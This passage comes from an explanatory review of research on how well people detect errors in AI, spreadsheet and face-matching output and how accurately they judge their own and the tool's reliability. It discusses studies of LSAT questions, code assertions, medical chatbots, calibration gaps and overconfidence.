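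Face recognition has improved a lot since 2015, so these error rates are a poor guide to how passport checks perform today. The comparison between the three groups is more useful, because they all did the same task with lists from the same software. It applies best to judgments people make by looking at an output. It applies less well to a clerk who can check a summary against a claim file, because the officers had no comparable way to check.

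A computer's answer can also make people's judgment worse. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people saw pairs of faces labeled as matching or not matching. When a label was wrong, people were generally less accurate than when the computer gave no answer. People who review AI output can therefore find it harder to overrule a wrong answer than to answer the question alone.

People also reject correct answers. Mueller and colleagues asked 110 people in London to judge 160 pairs of faces, first alone and then with a face recognition system. They told participants that the system had been over 99.9% accurate in the past, and it was right about every pair in the experiment. Participants did better with its help, but they often overruled it, and nobody got every pair right. In one version, with 56 of the participants, those who did better alone also made better use of the system's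 answers.

### Spreadsheets that look finished

As with chatbots, many people learn to use spreadsheets at work, produce something that looks finished, and rarely hear about their mistakes. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviewed decades of spreadsheet research. Detailed inspections of 85 working spreadsheets found errors in 94%. Most of the inspections were commercial audits, and companies may choose unusually large or important spreadsheets to audit, so the figure for all spreadsheets could be lower.

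In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone made errors in an average of 3.9% of spreadsheet cells. A single wrong cell can make the final result wrong. If a result depends on 25 cells and each has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.961²⁵, or about 63%.

People are worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) compares how many errors people find when they check every word, formula or line of code.

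| What people checked | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Text with misspellings that are not words ("ther" for "there") | 85–95% |
| Text with misspellings that are other words ("love" for "live") | About 70% |
| Spreadsheets with planted errors, one inspector | 50–60% |
| Software code, one inspector | 40–60% |
| Software code, a group of inspectors | 70–80% |

Panko's later review reports a lower detection rate for one person checking code, 20% to 40%. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), inspectors found 54 of the 97 errors that people had made naturally, or 56%. This is similar to the result for planted errors, which could have been easier or harder to find than real ones. Software designed to flag suspicious cells was almost useless on the same spreadsheets.

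Groups find more errors than individuals, but their members tend to overlook the same ones. If three inspectors each found half of the errors, independently of one another, together they would find about 87.5%. Groups checking code found only 70% to 80%, which suggests that their misses overlapped. A second reviewer may therefore add less protection than individual detection rates would suggest.

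Whether a checker catches an error depends heavily on the kind of error. Panko describes an experiment in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% caught even the simplest errors, fewer than 10% caught three of the others, and nobody found all 14. Omissions are especially hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. The insurance clerk faces the same difficulty when a summary leaves out a policy exclusion.

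In a 1993 study that Panko cites, more experienced users inspected spreadsheets faster than less experienced ones but found no more errors. The theory of learning from feedback predicts this pattern.

The evidence on whether experience helps people avoid errors is weaker. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes an experiment in which 35% of the spreadsheets by business students with little or no experience contained errors, compared with 24% of those by students with at least 250 hours of experience. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 17 people in the experienced group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

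People also underestimated how likely they were to be wrong. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008), 80 students built a two-year income forecast from a written description. All had taken a course that taught spreadsheets, so they had more instruction than many office workers. Those working alone put the chance that they had made an error at 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. Groups of three put it at 13%, and 27% of their spreadsheets had errors. The groups' estimates were closer to the truth mainly because they made fewer mistakes. When Panko showed one class the results and asked the students who had worked alone whether they were among the few who had got it right, well over half raised their hands.

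*Spreadsheet Errors* lists another experiment in which working in groups helped less. Errors appeared in 79% of the spreadsheets made by people working alone, 78% of those made by pairs, and 64% of those made by groups of four.

Catching some errors can make overconfidence worse. Panko cites a study of ship's officers in a simulator who repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels. Each time they avoided a collision, they became more confident in their skill. Someone who fixes three mistakes in an AI-written report may likewise feel that the checking worked, without knowing how many mistakes are left.

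These students were judging their own work, and people may be less attached to a chatbot's formula than to one they wrote themselves. The inspection experiments are a closer comparison, but the inspectors knew to look for errors and examined every cell, and few people read AI output that carefully.

### Why a more reliable tool can be harder to check

Most of these experiments contained many more errors than a reviewer would see at work. In the tests of passport officers, there was something to spot in about half of the cases, but White and colleagues cite an estimate that only one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied it in visual search, which means looking for a particular item among many others, as a security officer does when checking luggage for weapons.

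In face matching, too, people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rarer. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only 10% were. They add that the effect also occurs among professionals.

In 1,000 pairs, people would therefore miss 125 of 500 mismatches in the first case and about 50 of 100 in the second. Mismatches fell by 80%, but missed mismatches fell by only 60%. The same could happen when a company switches to a more accurate chatbot. The reviewer would catch a smaller share of the chatbot's errors, so the number reaching the customer would fall, but by a smaller percentage than the number the chatbot makes.

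This is partly because people adjust how much evidence they need before flagging something. If one application in 400 were fraudulent, an officer with the hit and false alarm rates from the first passport test would be right only about once in every 29 flags. An officer who wanted to avoid so many false alarms would flag fewer people and miss more impostors.

Mueller and colleagues observed a shift of this kind. One group saw a score for how similar the system judged two faces to be, while another saw only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch". Both groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches. But those who saw only verdicts, nine out of ten of which were "match", became more inclined to say "match" themselves and so missed more mismatches. The shift appeared within the first 40 pairs, even in judgments they made before seeing the system's answer. Participants had nothing to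 lose by missing a mismatch, so border staff who know the consequences might shift less.

The same could happen to someone reviewing AI output. After approving dozens of good summaries in a row, the clerk has reason to expect the next one to be good too. That expectation is reasonable for most summaries, but it makes the rare bad one easier to miss.

### When professionals are well calibrated

Some professionals do judge their own accuracy well. Weather forecasters, who get regular feedback, are the standard example. Panko's 2008 paper contrasts expert bridge players, who are well calibrated, with blackjack dealers, who judge their chances at blackjack no better than laypeople do. Both groups see thousands of hands, but only the bridge players analyze each result in detail.

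Panko cites laboratory studies with similar results. In one, people learned after every question whether they had answered correctly, and their overconfidence shrank over a long series of questions. This is consistent with the beginner's bubble, which appeared after only a few cases and partly shrank as people saw more results. Together, the findings suggest that people need to receive and think about a lot of feedback before their confidence becomes realistic.

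Telling people how often others make errors may be a partial substitute. In a second experiment, Panko told some students what share of earlier participants had made errors on the same task. He describes the effect as modest.

Calibration alone would not enable a passport officer to spot an impostor. White and colleagues report that training with feedback on each decision can improve face matching, though only modestly. They also suggest adding known matches to officers' daily lists to measure how many they catch. If officers saw the results, they would learn about matches they had missed as well as people they had wrongly flagged. An employer could do the same with AI output by planting a few summaries with known errors among those the clerk reviews. This would also make errors more common, which might help the clerk stay alert to the real ones.

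## Experiments on whether ordinary users catch wrong AI answers

Researchers have tested how well people check AI outputs by showing them some that are wrong and some that are right, and recording how they respond. These experiments give more direct evidence than studies of passport officers and spreadsheet inspectors. Where researchers could count the errors people caught, people usually caught about half or fewer, and they also rejected many correct answers.

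### Logic questions and exam problems

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Participants saw ChatGPT-5's answer to each question before choosing their own. Four of the model's ten answers were wrong. The researchers set this error rate by choosing which questions to include, so the mistakes were the model's own.

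People counted as recovering from a wrong answer if they rejected it and chose the correct one. Those who saw only the model's answer recovered 27.5% of the time. The best of the four groups, which also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT-5, recovered 47.5% of the time (38 of 80 occasions). That group rejected 10.8% of the model's correct answers, compared with 37.5% for the group that saw only the answer. Recovery is a stricter measure than the hit rate because rejecting a wrong answer and then picking another wrong one doesn't count.

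The model alone was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw its explanations reached 72.5%, so they corrected some of its errors. The other three groups scored between 47% and 55.5%, and would have done better by accepting all of the model's answers. No group answered the questions without AI, so it is unclear how much the wrong answers misled people and how much the questions were too hard for them.

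An experiment with visual puzzles in the same paper did include such a group. Participants had to choose the panel that completed a pattern of shapes, and people without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. Other participants saw AI answers, 40% of which were wrong. They recovered from between 16.2% and 37.5% of the wrong answers, depending on what else they saw. Someone who cannot solve a puzzle will rarely recover from a wrong answer to it, even if they suspect the answer is wrong.

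In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that participants could not easily solve. Each of 125 high school graduates saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, had got four of the eight wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each accurate judgment.

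Half of the AI answers that people reviewed were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones and 60.4% of the correct ones, which is not much better than guessing. Four other groups, who also saw some kind of explanation, accepted between 46.9% and 58% of the wrong answers and between 66% and 75% of the correct ones. Depending on the group, 41% to 47% of the answers people accepted were wrong.

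Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only explanations with arguments for and against an answer help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this less strongly. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people make that distinction, can be calculated from the published rates. It is 0.16 for people who saw only the answer, 0.54 for those who saw both sides and 0.57 for those who saw the model's full reasoning. The two-sided explanations made people more suspicious, but not clearly better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. With 25 people in each group, the experiment is also too small to rank the explanations reliably. All the groups did much worse than the imaginary insurance clerk, whose d′ was about 1.53.

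Explanations may have helped more with the LSAT questions because those questions contain everything needed to answer them. A reader can compare each step of an explanation with the question and notice one that does not follow, but a high school graduate reading an advanced physics solution may be unable to tell whether it uses the right equation. If so, explanations mainly help people who could check the answer without one, given enough time.

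### Reading code and data analyses

Generated code is a useful test because programmers can often establish for certain whether it is right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) studied 86 people who could read Python, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each judged ten assertions (lines of code that check whether a program's result is correct) written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. About half of the assertions were wrong.

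Participants identified 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Those who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97 seconds.

One program returned the items that two lists had in common. Only 10% of participants noticed that one assertion about it was wrong, while 92% recognised a correct one. The wrong assertion looked plausible but failed whenever the first list contained a shared item twice, so testing it on such a list would have revealed the problem.

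Ten other developers talked through their reasoning while judging five assertions each. When they judged an assertion wrong, they had usually worked through an example that it failed on, often to confirm an earlier suspicion. In 12 of the 50 judgments, they relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion was right or wrong. Seven of those 12 judgments were mistaken, compared with four of the other 38. These figures do not prove that intuition caused the mistakes, because people may rely on intuition when a case is hard.

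Beginners have trouble even working out what generated code does. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 university students who had taken one introductory programming course. For each of five problems, the students read a description of a program and predicted what it should produce for three inputs, then read code written by Meta's Code Llama and predicted what that code would actually produce. The code was wrong in half of the 160 cases.

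Students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the programs, and they did significantly worse when the code was wrong. Although the researchers had told them the code might contain bugs, 29 of the 32 students predicted at least once that faulty code would produce what the description called for. They seem to have read the code as if it did what it was meant to do.

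Noticing that code is wrong is easier than predicting exactly what it will do, so the 32.5% does not measure how often students would notice errors. Half of the students said they had sometimes thought code was wrong without being able to work out its output, and they might have flagged some of the errors in an ordinary review.

People who can't program usually see only a chatbot's description of what its code did. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited marketing, sales and business development workers with no professional experience of programming or data science. Of 26 asked, 18 used tools like ChatGPT to analyze data at least weekly. The participants are probably the closest match in these experiments to informally self-taught users who know their subject.

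Ten of the participants reviewed eight analyses of sales data for a fictional television company. Llama 3.1, another Meta model, had produced the analyses, and the researchers made sure the written explanations described the code accurately. Every analysis had at least one flaw. A highlighted note warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and the three people who found the most mistakes could earn a bonus worth 75% of their base pay.

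Participants found many real flaws between them, but no flaw was caught by everyone. For example, when the researchers asked the model to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, it tested only $1,000, and half of the participants noticed. Although they worked in marketing and sales, most missed that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays. Like spreadsheet inspectors, they were better at spotting faulty logic than at noticing omissions.

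In a second survey, the researchers listed the model's work as separate steps, and eight of nine people noticed the problem with the price. When the list also offered alternative methods for each step, only four of nine did. The numbers are small, but some people found the alternatives too technical, and the extra detail may have distracted them from a simple mistake.

Every analysis was flawed, so the experiment cannot show how often these users would reject a good one. But some of their criticisms were wrong. One manager objected that the model should have used more of the data for testing than for training, when normal practice is the reverse. If users have mistaken ideas about a method, asking them to be more critical could produce more false alarms.

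### Vague answers in science lessons

An answer can also be poor without being false. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) asked 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 to investigate six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5. The pupils could ask as many questions as they liked and had to rate how useful each answer was. The researchers separately sorted the answers into clear explanations and vague, circular or superficial ones.

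Pupils rated 75.9% of the good answers and 71.4% of the poor ones as useful. Their average d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was 0.07, indistinguishable from guessing. When dissatisfied with a poor answer, they asked a follow-up question only about a third of the time. They eventually explained about half of the problems correctly in their own words.

The pupils may have been better judges than these figures suggest. They rated answers on a three-point scale, and the researchers counted the middle option as "useful" even though it described an answer as general or incomplete and not fully helpful. That description fits many of the poor answers, so some pupils may have recognised a vague answer and still been counted as missing it. But only 14 of the 63 pupils asked any follow-up questions, which is harder to reconcile with good judgement.

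The table below compares the experiments that reported how people responded to both good and bad outputs. A range means that groups saw different supporting information.

| What people judged | Participants | Model | Share of outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT questions | 80 people | ChatGPT-5 | 40% | 27.5–47.5% (recovery) | 10.8–45% |
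| Engineering entrance exam problems | 125 high school graduates | DeepSeek R1 | 50% | 42–53% | 25–40% |
| Assertions about Python programs | 86 programmers | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | About 50% | 49% | 26% |
| Science answers | 63 pupils | ChatGPT 3.5 | Not fixed in advance | 29% (vague answers) | 24% |

The tasks differ in difficulty and in what counts as catching an error, so the rates can't be used to rank the participants. But in several rows the values in the last two columns are close, which means that many flags came from general suspicion rather than from recognising an error.

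### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the AI's output, but in everyday use people also influence it by what they ask. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied the whole exchange in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Participants imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten medical scenarios. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Doctors had agreed on the right course of action and listed the relevant conditions.

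| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do.

Much of the difference between the models' scores and their users' scores arose before users had to judge an answer. The chatbots named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and in seven of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later. The same lack of knowledge can cause an error and keep the user from noticing it,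 because someone who does not know that a stiff neck matters may leave it out and then see nothing wrong with advice that ignores it.

The rest of the loss came between the conversation and the final answer. Chatbots named at least one relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but only about one third of users' final answers included one. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were on the doctors' lists. Users named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were on the lists. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users' own judgment seems to have added little.

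Over-reliance explains only part of this, since users also often dropped a correct suggestion. They also could not always have known that the advice was bad. Two people described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second person could not see the first conversation and would have needed medical knowledge, or another source, to see the danger.

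A few users did steer the conversation away from a mistake, and one seems to have held back a piece of information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it. Holding back information is a sensible way to check an answer without a medical textbook, and its use here shows that at least some laypeople can work out such methods for themselves.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their results in each scenario also poorly predicted how real people would do. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated users could therefore badly overestimate how well the public will use it.

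### Whether the obstacle is the tool or the subject

If people miss errors mainly because they don't know the subject, those who know it should catch many more. The best evidence for this comes from the engineering exam problems, where participants said how familiar each problem was before seeing the AI's answer. The table below shows how often they judged the answer correctly without seeing an explanation. Guessing would give 50%.

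| What participants said about the problem | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|
| They knew the answer immediately | 80.0% |
| They might solve it with more time | 47.4% |
| They could not solve it | 46.7% |

Knowing the answer made a large difference, but feeling able to work it out made almost none. The researchers chose problems that few participants would know, so the 80% for people who knew the answer probably rests on a small number of judgments. People who said they knew the answer also had to write it down before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less open to influence. In some groups that saw explanations, people who knew the answer did less well, at around 62% to 64%.

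Studies of students have had similar results. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), students judged ChatGPT's answers adequately where they knew enough physics. Where they knew less, they found it much harder to tell a complete solution from a ChatGPT answer that contained no false statement but missed the main point. Among the beginner programmers, those who had understood what a program was supposed to do correctly predicted the code's output 42% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had not. Stronger students may be better at both understanding the problem and predicting the output, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of understanding.

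General expertise seems to help less reliably than knowing the particular answer. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill or practice at writing assertions predicted how well people judged assertions. The marketing staff overlooked holidays even though they must have known that holidays affect sales. Virk and Liu suggest that people have trouble applying what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. A reviewer may have the necessary knowledge but not think of it while reading a fluent description of a statistical model.

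The French pupils who reported more knowledge of the science were worse at judging ChatGPT's answers. This is only weak evidence against the idea that subject knowledge helps, because the pupils rated their confidence in their knowledge and took no test of it. Overconfident pupils would have given themselves high ratings. The result is a reason not to use self-ratings to select reviewers.

Together, these results suggest that when people have to judge an output by reading it, not knowing the subject is a bigger obstacle than not knowing the tool. Knowing the tool may still help. For example, knowing that a chatbot needs complete information could have helped the people in the medical trial, even if they knew no more medicine.

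### Do the experiments make users look worse than they are?

People may catch wrong answers more often in real life than in an experiment with invented errors, strange tasks and outdated models. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. Some of the 18 studies it compares used artificial errors. In one, researchers inserted plausible false statements into a chatbot's responses while 77 people answered quiz questions, summarised articles and planned trips.

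The objection about invented errors does not apply to most of the experiments described above, because the models made the mistakes themselves. But the researchers still chose which mistakes people saw. Kaufman and Murali left out trivial assertions, for instance, and Cohen and colleagues picked challenging puzzles. These choices may have removed errors that users would easily catch. However, as models improve, the easy errors are likely to disappear first, and the remaining ones may more closely resemble those in the experiments.

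A stronger objection is that participants faced unfamiliar tasks without the tools they would normally have. A programmer at work can run code instead of just reading it, and a single good example would have exposed the faulty assertion about shared items. Real patients can feel their own symptoms and ask a relative for advice. Virk and Liu acknowledge that their participants might catch more errors in their usual work. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well people judge an output by reading it than of how well they check it against a source.

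Newer models make fewer mistakes, so fewer will reach the user, and they may be better at asking about symptoms the user left out. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether their users will benefit. A better model does not make its user better at finding the errors that remain. The LSAT experiment used a much newer model than the medical trial did, and its participants still recovered from fewer than half of the wrong answers.

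Other features of the experiments probably made users look better at catching errors than they are. Participants usually knew they were supposed to judge the output, and some received warnings or earned money for accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people who use a chatbot to get something done are not normally trying to evaluate it. The programmers spent more than two minutes per question on average, while an employee with a hundred outputs to approve might spend a few seconds on each.

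Errors are also rarer in real use than in most of these tests, where 40% or 50% of the items were wrong, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Even if they didn't, a larger share of their flags would be false alarms. Suppose the programmers reviewed 1,000 assertions, of which 50 were wrong, and flagged 49% of the wrong ones and 26% of the correct ones, as they did in the experiment. They would flag about 25 wrong assertions and almost 250 correct ones, so about one flag in 11 would be justified. Of the assertions they accepted, 3.5% would be wrong, compared with 5% before the review.

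These biases have opposite effects, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Only experiments in real workplaces could show which is larger, and Blanchard and colleagues report that such studies are rare for the chatbots they reviewed. Until there are more, the exact rates are a poor guide to how many errors a particular company's staff will catch.

It is also often unclear why people accept a wrong answer. They may never suspect it, they may suspect it but not check, or they may check and still miss the error. Of the 18 studies Blanchard and colleagues compared, nearly all measured whether people relied on the AI, but only two examined whether people suspected an error and six examined whether they checked. In the experiment with inserted falsehoods, some people hesitated over a false statement but still accepted it. They needed an easier way to check more than another reminder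 that chatbots make mistakes.

None of these experiments compared people who had taught themselves an AI tool with people who had learned it through instruction. Questions about participants' background with AI, when researchers included them, mostly covered how often participants used it or what they thought of it. Many participants were probably self-taught, but the results cannot show whether that made them better or worse at catching errors.

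Frequency of use is the closest available proxy for being self-taught, and it did not predict success in either of the programming experiments that examined it. This fits the prediction that practice without structured feedback does little to improve error detection. But the experiment with beginners had only 32 participants, whose course discouraged the use of AI, so it could easily have missed a benefit. Frequency of use is also an imperfect proxy, because a daily chatbot user may have had good training and an occasional user may have had none.

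## Experiments on whether users know when they and the tool are wrong

A person who catches few errors could still be a safe reviewer if they knew when to ask for help. The insurance clerk could send doubtful summaries to a claims specialist and approve the rest, but this would work only if the summaries they doubted were mainly the wrong ones. The clerk would also need to know roughly how often they and the chatbot are wrong, because someone who thinks nearly everything is right has little reason to consult anyone. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly by asking people how sure they are and comparing their answers with the facts.

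### How people rated their own work with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, asked 246 adults in the US to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the LSAT with ChatGPT-4o open beside each problem. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence after each answer and, at the end, estimated how many of the 20 they got right.

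Participants using AI averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 in a norm group of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study. But they thought they had got 16.5 right. The paper describes this as a gain of three points and an overestimate of four.

Fernandes and colleagues ran a second study with 452 people and promised extra pay for accurate self-estimates, in case participants in the first study had not tried to judge themselves accurately. This time they also recruited their own comparison group, which worked without AI.

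| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The promise of pay did not make ChatGPT users estimate their scores more realistically. But people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much, so the studies don't show that ChatGPT caused the overestimation. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5. Koch says the gap between performance and self-assessment widens with AI, which does not fit these figures. However, the comparison is weakened because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited to work without AI and only five of the 250 recruited to use ChatGPT, mostly for finishing too quickly.

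Participants in the first study also overestimated ChatGPT. Before starting, they expected it to get 16.5 of the 20 problems right on its own, and afterwards they estimated 17.7. It averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. A few people seem to have entered impossible numbers, but the estimate also rose in groups whose answers show no sign of this. Using the tool for 20 problems without learning the results therefore made people's estimates of it less accurate, as one would expect if they counted the errors they missed as successes.

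Many participants did little that could have revealed an error. Asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59% described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the answer, while 22% said they used it to check answers they had worked out themselves. According to Aalto University's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most people rarely sent more than one message per question. The first study's 11,944 messages average 2.4 per problem, so a minority must have sent many more.

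How much users overestimate their scores depends on how good the tool is. If a newer model got 19 of the 20 problems right and its users still guessed 17, they would underestimate their scores, but they would still have to find the one wrong answer.

Other studies also suggest that AI does not always shift self-assessment in the same direction. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a small study of a university statistics course, students with unrestricted access to a chatbot tended to be underconfident, while those without a chatbot tended to be overconfident. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which students who practised with unrestricted AI did worse in a later exam without it and did not notice the decline. People in that position may believe they could still check the work unaided.

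### Whether doubts fall on the wrong answers

Asking for help at the right moment requires discrimination, which means being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues measured it with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

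ChatGPT users had an average AUC of 0.62 in both studies, and people without AI had 0.61. In the first study, participants' average confidence was 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Each person gave only 20 answers, so some of these results may be random variation.

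An AUC of 0.62 would not help a reviewer much. Suppose 33 of 100 answers are wrong, roughly as in these studies, and a reviewer asks for help with the 20 they feel least sure about. If confidence follows separate bell curves for right and wrong answers, those 20 will include about nine wrong ones, compared with six or seven if the reviewer chose 20 at random. Either way, most of the wrong answers would remain among the 80 the reviewer kept.

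In these ratings, participants judged their own final answers, which could differ from ChatGPT's. A reviewer has to judge the tool's output directly, and people do not seem to do that any better. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 US adults read 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most had no specialist knowledge of the subjects.

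The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so if it picks option C in a multiple-choice question, researchers can look up the probability it assigned to C compared with the other options. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and looked up the probability of "true". Users do not normally see these numbers.

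| Model | Questions | AUC of users' confidence | AUC of the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Short trivia questions | 0.59 | 0.78 |

At an AUC of 0.78, about 14 of the 20 least certain answers in the earlier example would be wrong, instead of nine. The model therefore contained the information needed to find many of the errors, but the text people read did not convey it.

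Steyvers and colleagues also found a calibration gap, meaning that users' confidence matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, users' main error was overconfidence. The researchers had deliberately included many questthat the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to a more reliable chatbot would have looked overconfident here even if their expectations were reasonable elsewhere. This problem does not affect the AUC, which does not depend on how many answers are wrong.

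### Long explanations and confident wording

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how the models presented their answers. Some answers came with a long explanation of about 60 to 115 words, some with a short one of about 25 to 35, and others with only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Each person saw a mixture of these styles across the 40 questions.

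People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. This is a problem for the clerk if a detailed summary feels more trustworthy than a brief one, because the amount of detail is not evidence that the summary is right. Checking the details against the file could reveal an error.

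People trusted an answer much less when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure", which could help them if the wording reflected the model's real chance of being right. To estimate the benefit, the researchers reanalyzed only the collected responses in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. Users' calibration and discrimination were both better in this subset. The improvement is simulated, because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that consistently worded its answers this way.

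Even in the simulation, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across those experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Better signals of uncertainty could therefore help laypeople decide when to consult an expert, but laypeople who correct the model without one may make its answers less accurate.

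A user might try to get the same signal by asking the chatbot how sure it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models' stated confidence is mostly too high and does not measure the same thing as their internal probabilities. Koch describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed, even after the system was gone.

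Fact-checking experiments have also found that people can be confident in wrong judgments. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people given AI explanations or retrieved documents reported an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the judgments they got wrong. They were less confident with explanations than with retrieved documents, whether their judgments were right or wrong. A reviewer who feels less sure about everything will ask for help more often, but not necessarily on the judgments they got wrong.

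### People who say they understand AI

People who know more about AI might judge their work with it more accurately. Fernandes and colleagues gave ChatGPT users a 31-item AI literacy questionnaire, asking them to rate their technical understanding of AI and their ability to appraise it critically and use it in practice.

People who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more (correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second). They were also more confident in their answers but did not score reliably better. In the second study, they were somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (a correlation of −0.21), but there was no reliable link in the first. People who rated themselves higher on critical appraisal and practical use were also more confident, but the links between these ratings and overestimation were weaker and mostly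 not statistically significant.

These correlations are small. In a random pair of participants, the one with the higher technical rating would have the larger overestimate about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. A manager could learn very little about one employee's judgment from such a rating.

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The studies do not establish this, because they measured a correlation and participants rated their own AI literacy instead of being tested on it. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their performance on a logic test. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have attributed this to their understanding of AI and rated it higher. The results don't show whether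 an AI literacy course would make people more or less realistic.

The researchers did not classify participants by how they had learned to use AI. A high technical rating could come from a computer science degree or from a year of experimenting at home. The results therefore cannot show whether self-taught users judge themselves less accurately than trained ones.

### The Dunning–Kruger effect and its critics

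The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of the least skilled people to overestimate themselves most. If this holds for reviewers, those who most need help will be the least likely to ask for it. The effect compares people of different skill, whereas the beginner's bubble concerns how confidence changes as someone gains experience.

In 1999, Kruger and Dunning tested students at Cornell University on humour, logical reasoning and grammar. On one logic test, the lowest-scoring quarter did better than only about 12% of participants on average, but thought they had done better than 68%. The highest-scoring quarter underestimated how well they had done compared with others. Kruger and Dunning argued that people often need the same knowledge to do a task and to recognise mistakes in it. For example, someone who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it and see nothing wrong with the sentence.

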